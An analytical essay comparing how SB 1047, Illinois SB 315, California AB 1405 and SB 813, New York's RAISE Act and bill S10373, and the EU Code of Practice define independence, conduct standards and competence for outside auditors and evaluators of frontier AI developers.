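# Who counts as a qualified auditor: the wording in SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

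## The texts compared and the kinds of outside check they require

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Illinois and the drafters of a European code of practice have written rules for the companies that train the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. They worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or that it could escape its developer's control. Most of the rules rely on the developer to assess these dangers and publish or file an account of its findings. A few also involve an assessor, an outside party that checks the developer.

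A rule that requires an outside check must specify who is qualified to do it, because the developer usually chooses and pays the assessor. Otherwise, a company could comply by hiring one of its own investors, or a firm that had never examined an AI model. A law requiring a financial audit can refer to licensed accountants, but frontier AI has no comparable profession. The law firm Latham & Watkins warned clients in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that financial auditors and compliance consultants may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence.

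The public is also badly placed to judge an audit's result. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, the auditor would have read unredacted material and the public would have received a redacted report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, has the same arrangement. Readers of a redacted report must trust much of what the auditor concludes, and the qualification clause is their basis for doing so. The clause also matters to developers. In Illinois, the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to have a third party perform an independent audit, so a company whose auditor turned out not to be independent might have failed to obtain an audit at all.

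Four questions run through the comparison of these clauses:

- Is the assessor independent? The independence test is the wording on which ties to the developer disqualify an assessor.
- How must it work? The conduct standard governs this, often by reference to "best practices".
- What must it know? The competence test covers knowledge, experience and staff.
- Who decides whether a particular assessor qualifies?

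A text can cover one of these questions in detail and not address another. SB 1047, for instance, had a conduct standard but no competence test in the audit clause itself.

### Compliance audits and model evaluations

An outside check can be a compliance audit or a model evaluation. In a compliance audit, the assessor examines documents, records and internal controls to determine whether the developer met its legal duties and followed its own safety procedures. In a model evaluation, the assessor tests the model to estimate what it can do or how well its safeguards work. The tests might include sets of questions, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) or human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help.

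Suppose a developer commits, in its published procedures, to test before every release whether the model can help with biological weapons, and not to release a model that scores above a set limit. An auditor would check whether staff ran the test, whether the people deciding on the release received the score, and whether they respected the limit. An evaluator would run the test, or a better one. A developer can pass an audit by following a weak procedure exactly, and an evaluator may find a dangerous capability in a model even though its developer has broken no rule.

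The enrolled version of SB 1047, the final text that both chambers passed and sent to the governor, would have required developers to retain an auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor would have assessed compliance with the section on developers' safety duties. That section would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" remained, a term that included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon. An auditor would therefore have needed some view of the danger itself to report on compliance, although no clause required it to run its own tests. To make the audit feasible, the bill would have required developers to state the requirements of their safety protocols objectively, and in enough detail for a third party to see readily whether they had followed them. Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the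 tests.

The audit in Illinois's SB 315 is narrower in scope. It covers Section 10 of the Act, under which a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Because the developer writes the framework, the auditor is largely checking whether the company has kept its own promises. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations. SB 315 does not include the central provision of the Californian bill, a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. But Section 10 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor would struggle to check such a statement without understanding the risk. That may be one reason Illinois wants auditors with access to technical safety expertise.

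SB 315 requires only disclosure about outside model evaluation. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. With each new model, a large developer must also summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently report that none were involved and still comply. The Act sets no qualifications for these evaluators, and its audit clause applies only to the auditor.

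The European text has the opposite emphasis. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Providers that sign the Code evaluate their own models. Under Appendix 3.5 they must also ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct evaluations, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or a search for qualified evaluators fails. The Code's detailed wording on qualifications applies to these external evaluators. Providers must then explain their choice of evaluator in the Model Report, a document on risks and safeguards that they give to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them.

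A second group of evaluators tests the model after release. Under Measure 3.5, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, signatories commit to giving an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model, and they publish their own criteria for selecting them. This group's testing, like the first group's, produces no finding on whether the company has kept to the Code.

California's SB 813 involves both compliance auditing and model evaluation. The signed text, which GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which makes it a compliance audit. But the bodies that the state may designate under the law, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), qualify through expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model, which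 is closer to an evaluator's skill. An IVO need not perform compliance audits to register. In an earlier version, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a "covered audit" could be either a check of compliance with state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard".

### External assurance under Measure 8.1 of the EU Code

The Code contains something that resembles a compliance audit, but it leaves much of the decision about using outside auditors to the signatory. Measure 8.1 covers how the company divides responsibility for systemic risk internally. One responsibility is assurance, which means telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk are adequate. The assurance must be internal and, "as appropriate", external. The Code's list of the levels of the organisation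 that may carry these responsibilities includes third-party auditors only "if available".

The phrase "as appropriate" puts some limit on the signatory's choice. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a signatory with a very risky model and a weak internal audit team would struggle to justify having no outside assurance. But the signatory makes that judgement first. It is also presumed to have fulfilled the Measure if it assigns the four responsibilities as the Code describes. For assurance, this means giving the task to someone such as a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function and, as appropriate, external assurance. For small and medium-sized companies, periodic assessment by the supervisory board replaces this arrangement.

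Measure 8.1 has no qualification clause and no competence test. The Code defines "independent external" and uses the term for evaluators, but Measure 8.1 refers only to "external assurance", so on its face the definition does not apply to it. The assurance goes to the company's own board. The list of outside reports that a signatory must include in its Model Report covers those of model evaluators and security reviewers, but not those of assurance providers.

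An Illinois auditor will assess whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Under Measure 1.3 of the Code, the signatory makes that assessment itself, at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market. It also records any lapses and plans remedies where it sees a risk of further lapses. For security, however, Appendix 4.5 calls for independent external reviews where internal expertise is inadequate.

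These differences make a word-for-word comparison of the qualification clauses misleading. The Code's requirement of significant expertise in a particular systemic risk suits someone designing a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. Someone checking release approvals against a written framework needs less of that expertise and more skill in examining records and internal controls. The Code's longer wording therefore does not prove that its drafters took a stricter view of the same work. The timing also differs. An Illinois auditor will report on the company once a year, whereas evaluators under the Code examine a particular model, at the latest before it reaches the European market.

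SB 1047 and SB 315 can fairly be compared because both require an annual compliance audit. None of the state laws requires an equivalent of the Code's external evaluators. When the Code and the state laws share a phrase, such as "best practices" or "independent", the first step is to establish which task the phrase applies to.

### Legal force and coverage

The texts also differ in whether anyone has to obey them. The table gives their position in September 2026.

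| Text | Date | Legal force | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Passed August 2024 | None; vetoed in 2024 | Annual compliance audit |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary; linked to Article 55 of the AI Act | Model evaluation; external assurance "as appropriate" |
| SB 53 (California) | In effect 1 January 2026 | Binding | No audit; disclosure of the approach to using third parties |
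| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | In effect 1 January 2027 | Binding from that date | No audit; disclosure of the approach to using third parties |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026 | Binding; audits from 1 January 2028 | Annual compliance audit |
| SB 813 (California) | Signed 9 September 2026 | Duties for a state agency; use of an IVO is voluntary | Compliance audit or risk assessment by an IVO |
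| AB 1405 (California) | Signed 9 September 2026 | State law | Registry of AI auditors |

Illinois is so far the only state to have put an audit duty for these developers into law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act follow much the same template but have no audit duty, as legislators in both states dropped earlier audit clauses. Large developers in those two states must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, which Latham & Watkins call a self-described policy commitment rather than a mandate. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) describes the Illinois law as a step from disclosure to independent verification. Law firms differ on the date Governor JB Pritzker signed it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives 6 July, and Latham & Watkins give 7 July.

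The Illinois audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer may instead comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal text must require independent third-party audits of the developer's risk assessment and incident reporting, which is slightly different from the audit Illinois requires.

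The Code has less direct force. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act binds providers of models with systemic risk whether or not they sign the Code, and following the Code is one way to show that they comply. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the article's four duties: to evaluate models, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep models secure. As CSET summarises them, none of these duties specifies an outside evaluator; the Code adds that. CSET also wrote that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", but under the Code's more cautious wording, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A provider that declines to sign, as Meta had announced by July 2025 that it would, avoids Appendix 3.5 but still has to satisfy Article 55 by other means.

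SB 813 and AB 1405 set rules for AI assessors but do not require developers to hire them. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028, but no developer has to engage one or undergo a covered audit, according to the text GovBuddy reproduces. An audit under a recognised standard may still help a developer in court, because it is relevant, though not conclusive, to a claim that the developer's AI caused harm. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the news site CIO Dive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the site that the two laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

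SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 apply to models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois closely followed the other two states' definitions and thresholds. SB 813 has no such threshold.

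SB 1047 used the same threshold for computing power, but its second threshold was a training cost above $100 million rather than company revenue. It also covered a company that fine-tuned (trained further) an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A well-funded start-up with no sales could therefore have needed an audit under SB 1047, whereas in Illinois it would not need one until the combined revenue of the start-up and its affiliates passed $500 million.

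In 2025, CSET put the EU threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and named GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above it. The Code also sets no minimum revenue for external evaluation, though smaller signatories may ask the AI Office for help arranging it.

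## Independence tests: which ties to the developer disqualify an assessor

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to retain a "third-party auditor" to perform an "independent audit", but the enrolled bill defines neither term. "Third-party" presumably excludes the developer's internal audit team. It does not clearly exclude a firm that the developer partly owns, or one that owns shares in the developer.

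The bill left the details to California's Government Operations Agency, which had to issue binding rules by 1 January 2027 to protect the integrity and independence of audits. But the audit duty began on 1 January 2026, so developers could have hired their first auditors before any rule on independence existed. The audit clause also mistakenly required auditors to follow regulations issued under the subdivision on computing thresholds, instead of the next one, which covered auditing. A court would probably have read the clause as referring to the correct subdivision, especially as another clause set penalties for auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke any regulation issued under the same section.

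SB 1047 would have barred members of the proposed Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved the auditing rules, from having a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. The ban did not cover auditors.

Senator Andrew Gounardes used almost the same audit wording when he introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a large developer to retain "a third party to perform an independent audit". It did not define independence, restrict financial ties or regulate payment, and it gave no agency power to write audit rules. If a developer had hired one of its own shareholders, the attorney general would have had to persuade a court, without a statutory test, that the audit was not independent.

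### Financial interest, dependence and impairment

The later texts are more detailed, but Illinois's test concerns financial interests in the developer, while the EU Code's concerns dependence on it. A financial interest gives an assessor a reason to want the developer to prosper. For example, an assessor that owns shares in the company loses money if a bad report lowers their price. Dependence gives an assessor a reason to keep the developer happy, because one that earns most of its income from a single company might have to close if that company stopped hiring it.

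The enrolled text of SB 315 bars a large developer from retaining an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party". This rules out both an auditor with shares in the developer and an audit start-up in which the developer has invested. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest" or set a minimum size, so even one share in the developer would seem to disqualify an audit firm. It is less clear whether a loan or a holding through an investment fund counts.

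For conflicts that fall short of this, SB 315 relies on disclosure. The audit report must list the people involved, disclose any conflicts of interest they have, and describe the auditor's procedures for managing such conflicts. The text does not require the auditor to remove anyone from the audit, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes these provisions as conflict-of-interest "screening". The public should be able to read the disclosures, since the permitted grounds for redaction, such as trade secrets and cybersecurity, would rarely cover them.

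Read literally, the Illinois ban does not cover an audit firm owned by the same holding company as the developer, because neither subsidiary owns any part of the other and so neither has a financial interest in the other. SB 315 defines "affiliate" to include companies under common control, but the audit clause does not use the term. To challenge such an audit, the Attorney General would have to argue that a sister company is not a "third party" or that its audit is not "independent".

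A pending New York bill would close that gap. Gounardes introduced S10373 in May 2026 to add an annual outside check to the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026). Under the bill, a "third party verifier" could not be an affiliate of the developer. The bill would also forbid either from having a "financial stake" in the other, but only until 1 January 2029. After that date, developers could hire only verifiers accredited by a state office, which would consider how well each applicant handled conflicts of interest.

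The EU Code's glossary defines an "independent external" party as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The party must also be free from the signatory's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations. The definition requires this freedom "including through" contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies. The glossary treats the items that follow "including" as the minimum, so even an evaluator with no ties to the signatory needs a suitable contract and a policy on conflicts.

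If a signatory buys a tenth of an evaluation company, the evaluator's independence under Samwald and colleagues' definition depends on whether it now relies on the signatory for money or management. In Illinois the purchase alone would disqualify an auditor. The Code is harder to apply when the evaluator owns a few shares in the signatory. The evaluator then has an interest in the signatory's success but hardly depends on it, so the conflict-of-interest policy would have to deal with the shares.

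As enacted, the California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026) covers any financial, business, employment or other interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" an auditor's independence or objectivity. An earlier version banned any financial interest in the client other than payment for the audit. The enacted test is broader because it can cover a business partnership or a family connection. It is also more lenient, since an auditor with a trivial shareholding could argue that no reasonable person would expect it to matter.

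AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence standards if they comply with their profession's rules, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An accounting firm and a specialist AI auditor could therefore bid for the same audit under different independence rules.

### Fees, repeat business and consulting work

No text disqualifies an assessor merely for accepting an ordinary fee. SB 315 allows a developer to pay the auditor for its services, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law-firm summary, describes the rule as a ban on any financial interest "other than payment for the service". Under AB 1405, reasonable compensation for performing an audit is not "by itself" a prohibited interest, wording that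 allows a regulator to weigh a large fee together with some other tie.

The Code's definition does not mention fees. "Financial dependence" cannot mean receiving any money or support at all from the signatory, because Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to provide their external evaluators with resources. It must therefore refer to how much the evaluator relies on the signatory, but the Code sets no percentage. A firm that earns 5% of its revenue from one developer is surely safe, and one that earns 90% is surely not. Between those figures, the best guide is a recital that says to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. On that reading, income creates dependence when it is large enough to make the evaluator reluctant to report a danger. The principle is sensible but gives a firm little help in deciding whether it can accept a contract.

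Illinois's rule is easier to apply but allows more. An auditor could earn 90% of its revenue from the developer it audits without having a financial interest in it, in the ordinary sense of the phrase. The Attorney General could still argue that such an audit is not "independent", a word SB 315 also uses. The developer would reply, probably with the stronger argument, that legislators addressed money specifically in the sentences on financial interests and payment, and chose not to limit the size of the fee.

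Repeat business can put pressure on an auditor even when the fee for each audit is fixed in advance. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1.2 million a year. When the auditor writes its first report, it can count on only that year's fee. The other $4.8 million it could earn over five years depends on the developer hiring it again. An explicit promise to renew in return for a clean report would probably break the Illinois rule, because the later fees would be conditioned on the results. It would be much harder to catch a developer that just chose a more lenient auditor the next year.

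None of the texts requires developers to change assessors after a set number of years or to explain why they dropped one. Under the Code, a signatory and an evaluator could reduce the pressure on the evaluator by agreeing to a long contract that the signatory could not end early. The Code does not specifically ask for such a term, but it would fit the requirement for "contractual safeguards".

Consulting raises a different problem, because an auditor may end up checking its own work. AB 1405 bars an auditor from evaluating a system, process or control that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client. The exception for audit pay does not cover consulting fees, so they count when a regulator assesses whether a relationship is likely to impair the auditor's judgement.

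SB 315 has no equivalent rule on self-review. It allows a developer to pay the auditor for "its services", a phrase that does not distinguish auditing from consulting. A firm could apparently write a developer's frontier AI framework and then audit compliance with it. If the same staff did both jobs, the report should disclose that as a conflict of interest, but the financial-interest ban would not prevent the arrangement. The Code has no express rule on self-review either. An evaluator that had built the signatory's internal tests would need to address this in its conflict-of-interest policy.

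Even an auditor that does no consulting gives some advice in its audit reports. SB 1047, the RAISE Act as introduced and SB 315 all call for recommendations in the report, and AB 1405 requires auditors to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix a deficiency. An auditor hired for a second year may therefore examine procedures that the developer adopted on the auditor's advice. Under AB 1405, a general recommendation probably does not amount to designing the procedure, but one so detailed that the developer copies it into its rulebook might.

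### Computing credits, job moves and shared funders

An evaluator needs access to the developer's model, and running large tests on it can be expensive. If needing this access counted as "operational dependence", no external evaluator could qualify under the Code. Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 require signatories to provide adequate computing budgets and model access, including, where appropriate, a version with few safeguards. Credits used to test the signatory's model should therefore not count against the evaluator. Credits for unrelated research or commercial products are harder to defend, since the evaluator would otherwise have to fund that work some other way.

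Access also gives the developer some power over the assessor's working conditions. Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer require the auditor to review documents on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The Code, unlike SB 315, bars signatories from undermining an external evaluation by storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. A developer that watched the tests could learn what the evaluator was looking for. Neither text treats security rules as a loss of independence, as long as the assessor remains free to reach its own conclusions.

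California has the most detailed rules on staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Under AB 1405, individuals may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while they are participating in the audit. An audit firm also may not assign someone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months, if that person had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, the matters under audit. For example, an engineer who worked on the client's safety tests would have to wait a year after leaving before joining an audit of those tests.

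AB 1405's enacted rules are narrower than those in an earlier version, which also prohibited an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. An individual auditor can now open job talks with the developer as soon as they finish the work. The prospect of a job can influence an auditor before any talks begin, and the only rule in AB 1405 that addresses this is its general duty of objectivity. S10373 would let New York's state office impose a waiting period on verifiers' employees who want to join a developer. SB 315 and the Code set no waiting periods, although an Illinois audit report would have to disclose a pending job offer as a conflict.

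Former employees may also keep shares in a developer long after they leave. After a year, the 12-month rule in AB 1405 no longer bars them from joining the audit, but their shares are still relevant to the general test of impairment.

Most of these tests miss a shared funder. Suppose an investor owns 20% of a developer and 40% of an evaluation company, and controls neither. Neither company has a stake in the other, so the Illinois ban and the New York bill's ban on financial stakes both allow the arrangement. The two companies are not affiliates either, because nobody controls both. The evaluator may depend heavily on the investor, but the Code's definition concerns dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries and its associates. AB 1405 is the most likely to cover this arrangement, through the words "other interest or relationship". A charitable foundation that gave grants to an evaluator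 and held shares in a developer would raise the same difficulty.

### One evaluator under every test

A hypothetical evaluation firm has annual revenue of $4 million, $1.2 million of it from one developer. The developer also gives the firm $200,000 in free credits for using its models, and one of the firm's partners owns shares in the developer. The fees do not depend on the firm's findings, and the developer wants to hire the firm for the outside check that each text covers.

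The fees make up 30% of the firm's revenue. If the credits also count as revenue, the developer provides $1.4 million of the firm's $4.2 million, or about 33%.

| Text and version | Fees | Free credits | Partner's shares | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled | No express limit | No express limit | No express ban | Eligible unless a court or later regulation gives "independent" a stricter meaning |
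| RAISE Act, as introduced | No express limit | No express limit | No express ban | Eligible unless a court gives "independent" a stricter meaning |
| EU Code, July 2025 | May amount to "financial dependence" | Acceptable if used for the evaluation | Conflict-of-interest policy must address them | Uncertain, mainly because of the fees |
| SB 315, enrolled | Allowed | Probably allowed | Disqualifying if they count as the firm's "financial interest" | Uncertain because of the shares |
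| AB 1405, enacted | Allowed "by itself" if reasonable and for the audit | Part of the overall relationship | Disqualifying if likely to impair independence | Probably ineligible if the partner works on the audit |
| S10373, as introduced (rules before 2029) | Allowed | Allowed if not tied to results | Disqualifying if they count as the firm's "financial stake" | Uncertain because of the shares |

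Illinois's SB 315 does not specify whether the partner's shares count as investments of the "third party", the audit firm. If they do, the developer cannot hire the firm. If they do not, and the partner works on the audit, the report must publicly disclose the conflict. If the partner stays off the audit, the report must describe the firm's procedures for managing conflicts but need not mention the shares.

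The words "financial stake" in S10373 raise the same question. S10373 is clearer than SB 315 about the credits, because it forbids developers from tying any "form of compensation" to the results. SB 315 refers only to "payment", so a developer could argue that the rule doesn't cover a promise of extra credits for a favourable report.

Under the Code, the firm's best argument is that it could survive losing this client because 70% of its revenue comes from elsewhere. The counterargument is that a firm of this size would probably have to dismiss staff if it lost $1.2 million, and its managers would know that when they wrote their report. Even if the other $2.8 million all comes from rival developers, the firm can still qualify, because the Code examines dependence on one signatory and its group.

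Of these texts, only AB 1405 clearly lets someone weigh the ties together. The fee alone is not a prohibited interest, but a fee of this size, free credits and a partner on the audit team who owns shares in the developer would together give a reasonable observer grounds to doubt the firm's independence. Removing the partner from the team might be enough for the firm to keep the engagement, especially if the shareholding was small. If the firm were a licensed accounting practice, the AICPA's rules on shareholdings would determine the outcome instead.

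The firm would also need different remedies for Illinois and the Code. If the partner sold the shares, the main objection in Illinois would disappear, but the firm would be just as dependent on the developer under the Code. If the partner kept the shares and the firm cut its work for the developer to $200,000 a year, about 7% of its remaining $3 million in revenue, that would largely settle the Code's concern about fees, but the Illinois ban would still apply.

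## "Best practices" as the standard for how an audit is done

The California Legislature's enrolled text of SB 1047 would have required developers to retain a third-party auditor "that conducts audits consistent with best practices for auditors". Because this standard for how audits are done appears in the sentence on whom developers must hire, it would also have determined who was eligible. The bill did not list qualifications for auditors, so a firm would have needed no licence, degree or experience with AI as long as it followed best practices.

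A standard for how an audit is done is awkward to use for choosing an auditor, because the developer has to choose before the audit, but nobody can judge the auditor's conduct until the work has begun. Developers could normally look at a firm's earlier audits, but in the first year no firm would have done any under SB 1047.

The best-practices sentence also placed the duty on the developer, so if an audit fell below best practice, the developer would have failed to retain the right kind of auditor. It was less clear whether the auditor would also have been in violation. SB 1047 would have penalized auditors who intentionally or recklessly violated the audit provisions, but an auditor could have argued that the best-practices sentence applied only to developers. The auditor's clear duties were to follow state regulations, produce a report with the required contents and not knowingly misrepresent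 anything material.

### The wording in each text

Later drafters changed the phrase, and with it the group whose practices count.

| Text and version | Conduct standard | Whose practices it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled (2024) | "best practices for auditors" | Auditors, field unspecified |
| AB 1405, as introduced and as amended in April 2025 | "generally accepted industry best practices" | An unspecified industry |
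| AB 1405, enacted (2026) | "widely recognized industry standards", if appropriate ones are available | Standard-setting bodies |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Financial auditors, plus an unspecified group |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 (2025) | "high scientific and technical rigour"; "at least state-of-the-art" techniques for some tasks | Researchers and model evaluators |

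SB 1047 required developers to take "industry best practices" into account when they reviewed their safety protocols each year. The different wording for audits, "best practices for auditors", suggests that the standard was the practices of the auditing profession, not those of AI companies, but it does not settle which auditors' practices applied.

The early drafts of AB 1405 were harder to interpret, because "industry" could mean the AI industry or the auditing industry. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the April 2025 version also required the audit report to explain how the client could meet "generally accepted industry standards". In that requirement, "industry" meant the client's industry. If it meant the same in the conduct clause, AI companies would have helped set the standard for their auditors.

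The copy of the bill in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), collected in March 2026, has "widely recognized industry standards" where an earlier version had "best practices". The change probably dates from the California Legislature's version of 9 July 2025. A standard is usually published, so a regulator can compare an audit with it, but a practice may be only what firms happen to do.

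Legislators then added an exception to the enacted text of AB 1405, so auditors must follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If no such standard fits a frontier developer's safety procedures, the conduct clause requires nothing, although the auditor must still be objective and competent.

The legislators also relaxed a disclosure rule. The March 2026 version required auditors to describe their protocols in enough detail for an outsider to assess whether they met industry standards. Under the enacted law, auditors instead file references to any standards they apply and describe the basis for any claims about their protocols' accuracy. An outsider will learn which standards an auditor uses but perhaps not how it applies them.

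According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois requires an auditor to satisfy both "generally accepted auditing standards" and "best practices". In American accounting, the first phrase means the rules for auditing financial statements. A strict reading would require an auditor to apply those rules to a document about biological weapons and stolen models. A court would more likely adapt their general principles, such as planning the work, gathering sufficient evidence and keeping records. "Best practices" must add something, presumably from security or AI evaluation, but the law does not specify what.

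New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, had an audit clause close to SB 1047's, but a court would have had to decide what counted as an acceptable audit without any regulation to guide it. The amended Act dropped the audit requirement, so it has no conduct standard for auditors.

### Three kinds of auditor, three audits

Which profession's best practices an auditor follows affects what the audit finds. For example, a developer's framework might commit it to testing every new model for hacking ability before release.

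A financial auditor would sample the year's releases and ask for the dated test report and signed approval for each. A security auditor would check who could alter the results and whether the test ran on an isolated network. An AI evaluator would ask whether the testers gave the model suitable software tools and enough attempts, since a model with one attempt and no tools may appear harmless.

Each auditor could follow the best practices of its own field and miss what the others found. The financial auditor might approve a complete set of records for a worthless test. The evaluator might confirm that the test was excellent without noticing that staff had skipped it for two models. A developer can't tell from the words "best practices" alone which of these audits to buy, and the cheapest is probably the one that involves no testing.

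### Standards that a court or agency could use

A court or agency applying these phrases could consult published standards, but the best-known ones have other purposes.

| Standard | What it covers | What it lacks for a developer's safety procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted auditing standards | Evidence, sampling and reporting in audits of financial statements | Anything on safety or AI |
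| AICPA attestation standards | Accountants' reports on other subjects, including compliance with laws | Criteria for a good safety procedure |
| US Government Accountability Office's "Yellow Book" | Audits of government bodies and programmes, including their effectiveness | Methods for examining AI models |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Management of information security | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
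| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI by any organisation that builds or uses it | Limits or tests specific to catastrophic risk |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks | A procedure for auditing compliance |

AB 1405 names the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American federal standards body, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as possible sources of an auditor's standards. Licensed accountants qualify for the law's special treatment of their profession only if they comply with the AICPA's attestation standards. That treatment covers the contents of the report, but it does not expressly exempt accountants from the separate duty to follow standards appropriate to the system they are auditing.

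The attestation standards are probably the best fit for a compliance audit. Under them, an accountant gathers evidence about whether a subject meets stated criteria and gives an opinion. The criteria must be objective and measurable enough for different accountants to reach similar conclusions, so how well the method works depends on how precisely the developer's framework is written. A promise to test every model for biological risk before release could serve as a criterion, but a promise to "take appropriate steps" could not, because two competent auditors might disagree about whether the company had kept it.

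NIST's guidance addresses the dangers more directly. An analysis by the California Legislature's Assembly privacy committee reproduces the twelve risks in NIST's profile for generative AI. The first is easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the others range from data privacy to environmental damage. An auditor could use the list to check whether a framework had ignored a risk, but not to decide how many records to examine or when a lapse is serious enough to report.

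An auditor of a frontier developer would probably have to combine several of these documents: attestation standards for the evidence, a security standard for the protection of the model, and evaluation research for the tests. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version the Senate passed, requires the audit report to set out the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed. The House made no amendments, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Readers will therefore be able to compare auditors' approaches, subject to redactions, even though the law doesn't prescribe one.

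### The year without rules in SB 1047

The drafters of SB 1047 did not intend "best practices for auditors" to be the only standard for long, because the bill required the Government Operations Agency to issue binding audit rules and renew them annually. But the agency's first deadline was a year after the audit duty began on 1 January 2026, so the phrase could have been the only standard for auditors' conduct for up to a year.

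The agency could have issued the rules before its deadline, but probably not before the audit duty began on 1 January 2026. The Board of Frontier Models had to approve the rules, and the bill did not provide for the board's nine members until that day. Five of them also needed state Senate confirmation.

The gap could have lasted longer if the agency had missed its deadline. The bill kept the original computing thresholds, which determined the models it covered, in force until the agency replaced them, but it included no such fallback for the audit rules. Developers would have carried on hiring auditors under the general phrase.

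Some guidance would have been available before the agency issued binding rules. SB 1047 required developers to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from NIST, the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and other reputable standard-setting organisations when meeting their obligations, including hiring an auditor. A developer could have done so and still rejected the guidance. The binding rules would have been stricter, since the agency had to make them at least consistent with guidance from the two federal bodies. It also had to take account of standards from self-regulatory bodies and input from industry, academics and the open-source community.

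The first audits might have influenced those rules. If a handful of firms had audited all the covered developers during 2026, their methods would have been the only practices available, and the agency would have had to consult the industry that had just paid for the audits. The resulting rules could have been grounded in experience, but they could also have made methods adopted in a rushed first year the official standard.

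### "Best practice" and "state of the art" in the EU Code

The EU Code, unlike the American legislation, defines "best practices". The glossary by Samwald and colleagues describes them as practices "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk at the time. The standard therefore depends on what the firms under scrutiny accept, whereas under SB 1047 it would have depended on auditors.

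Under this definition, if every provider tested for biological risk with a short multiple-choice quiz and regarded it as the best method available, the quiz would count as best practice even if independent biologists thought it useless. The glossary doesn't specify how many providers must agree, so it is unclear whether one cautious company could prevent a weak method from qualifying.

The Code reduces this problem with a second term, "state of the art", which it defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A method can be state of the art before providers accept it, so one developed by a university laboratory could qualify even if no provider uses it. According to the Code's first recital, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

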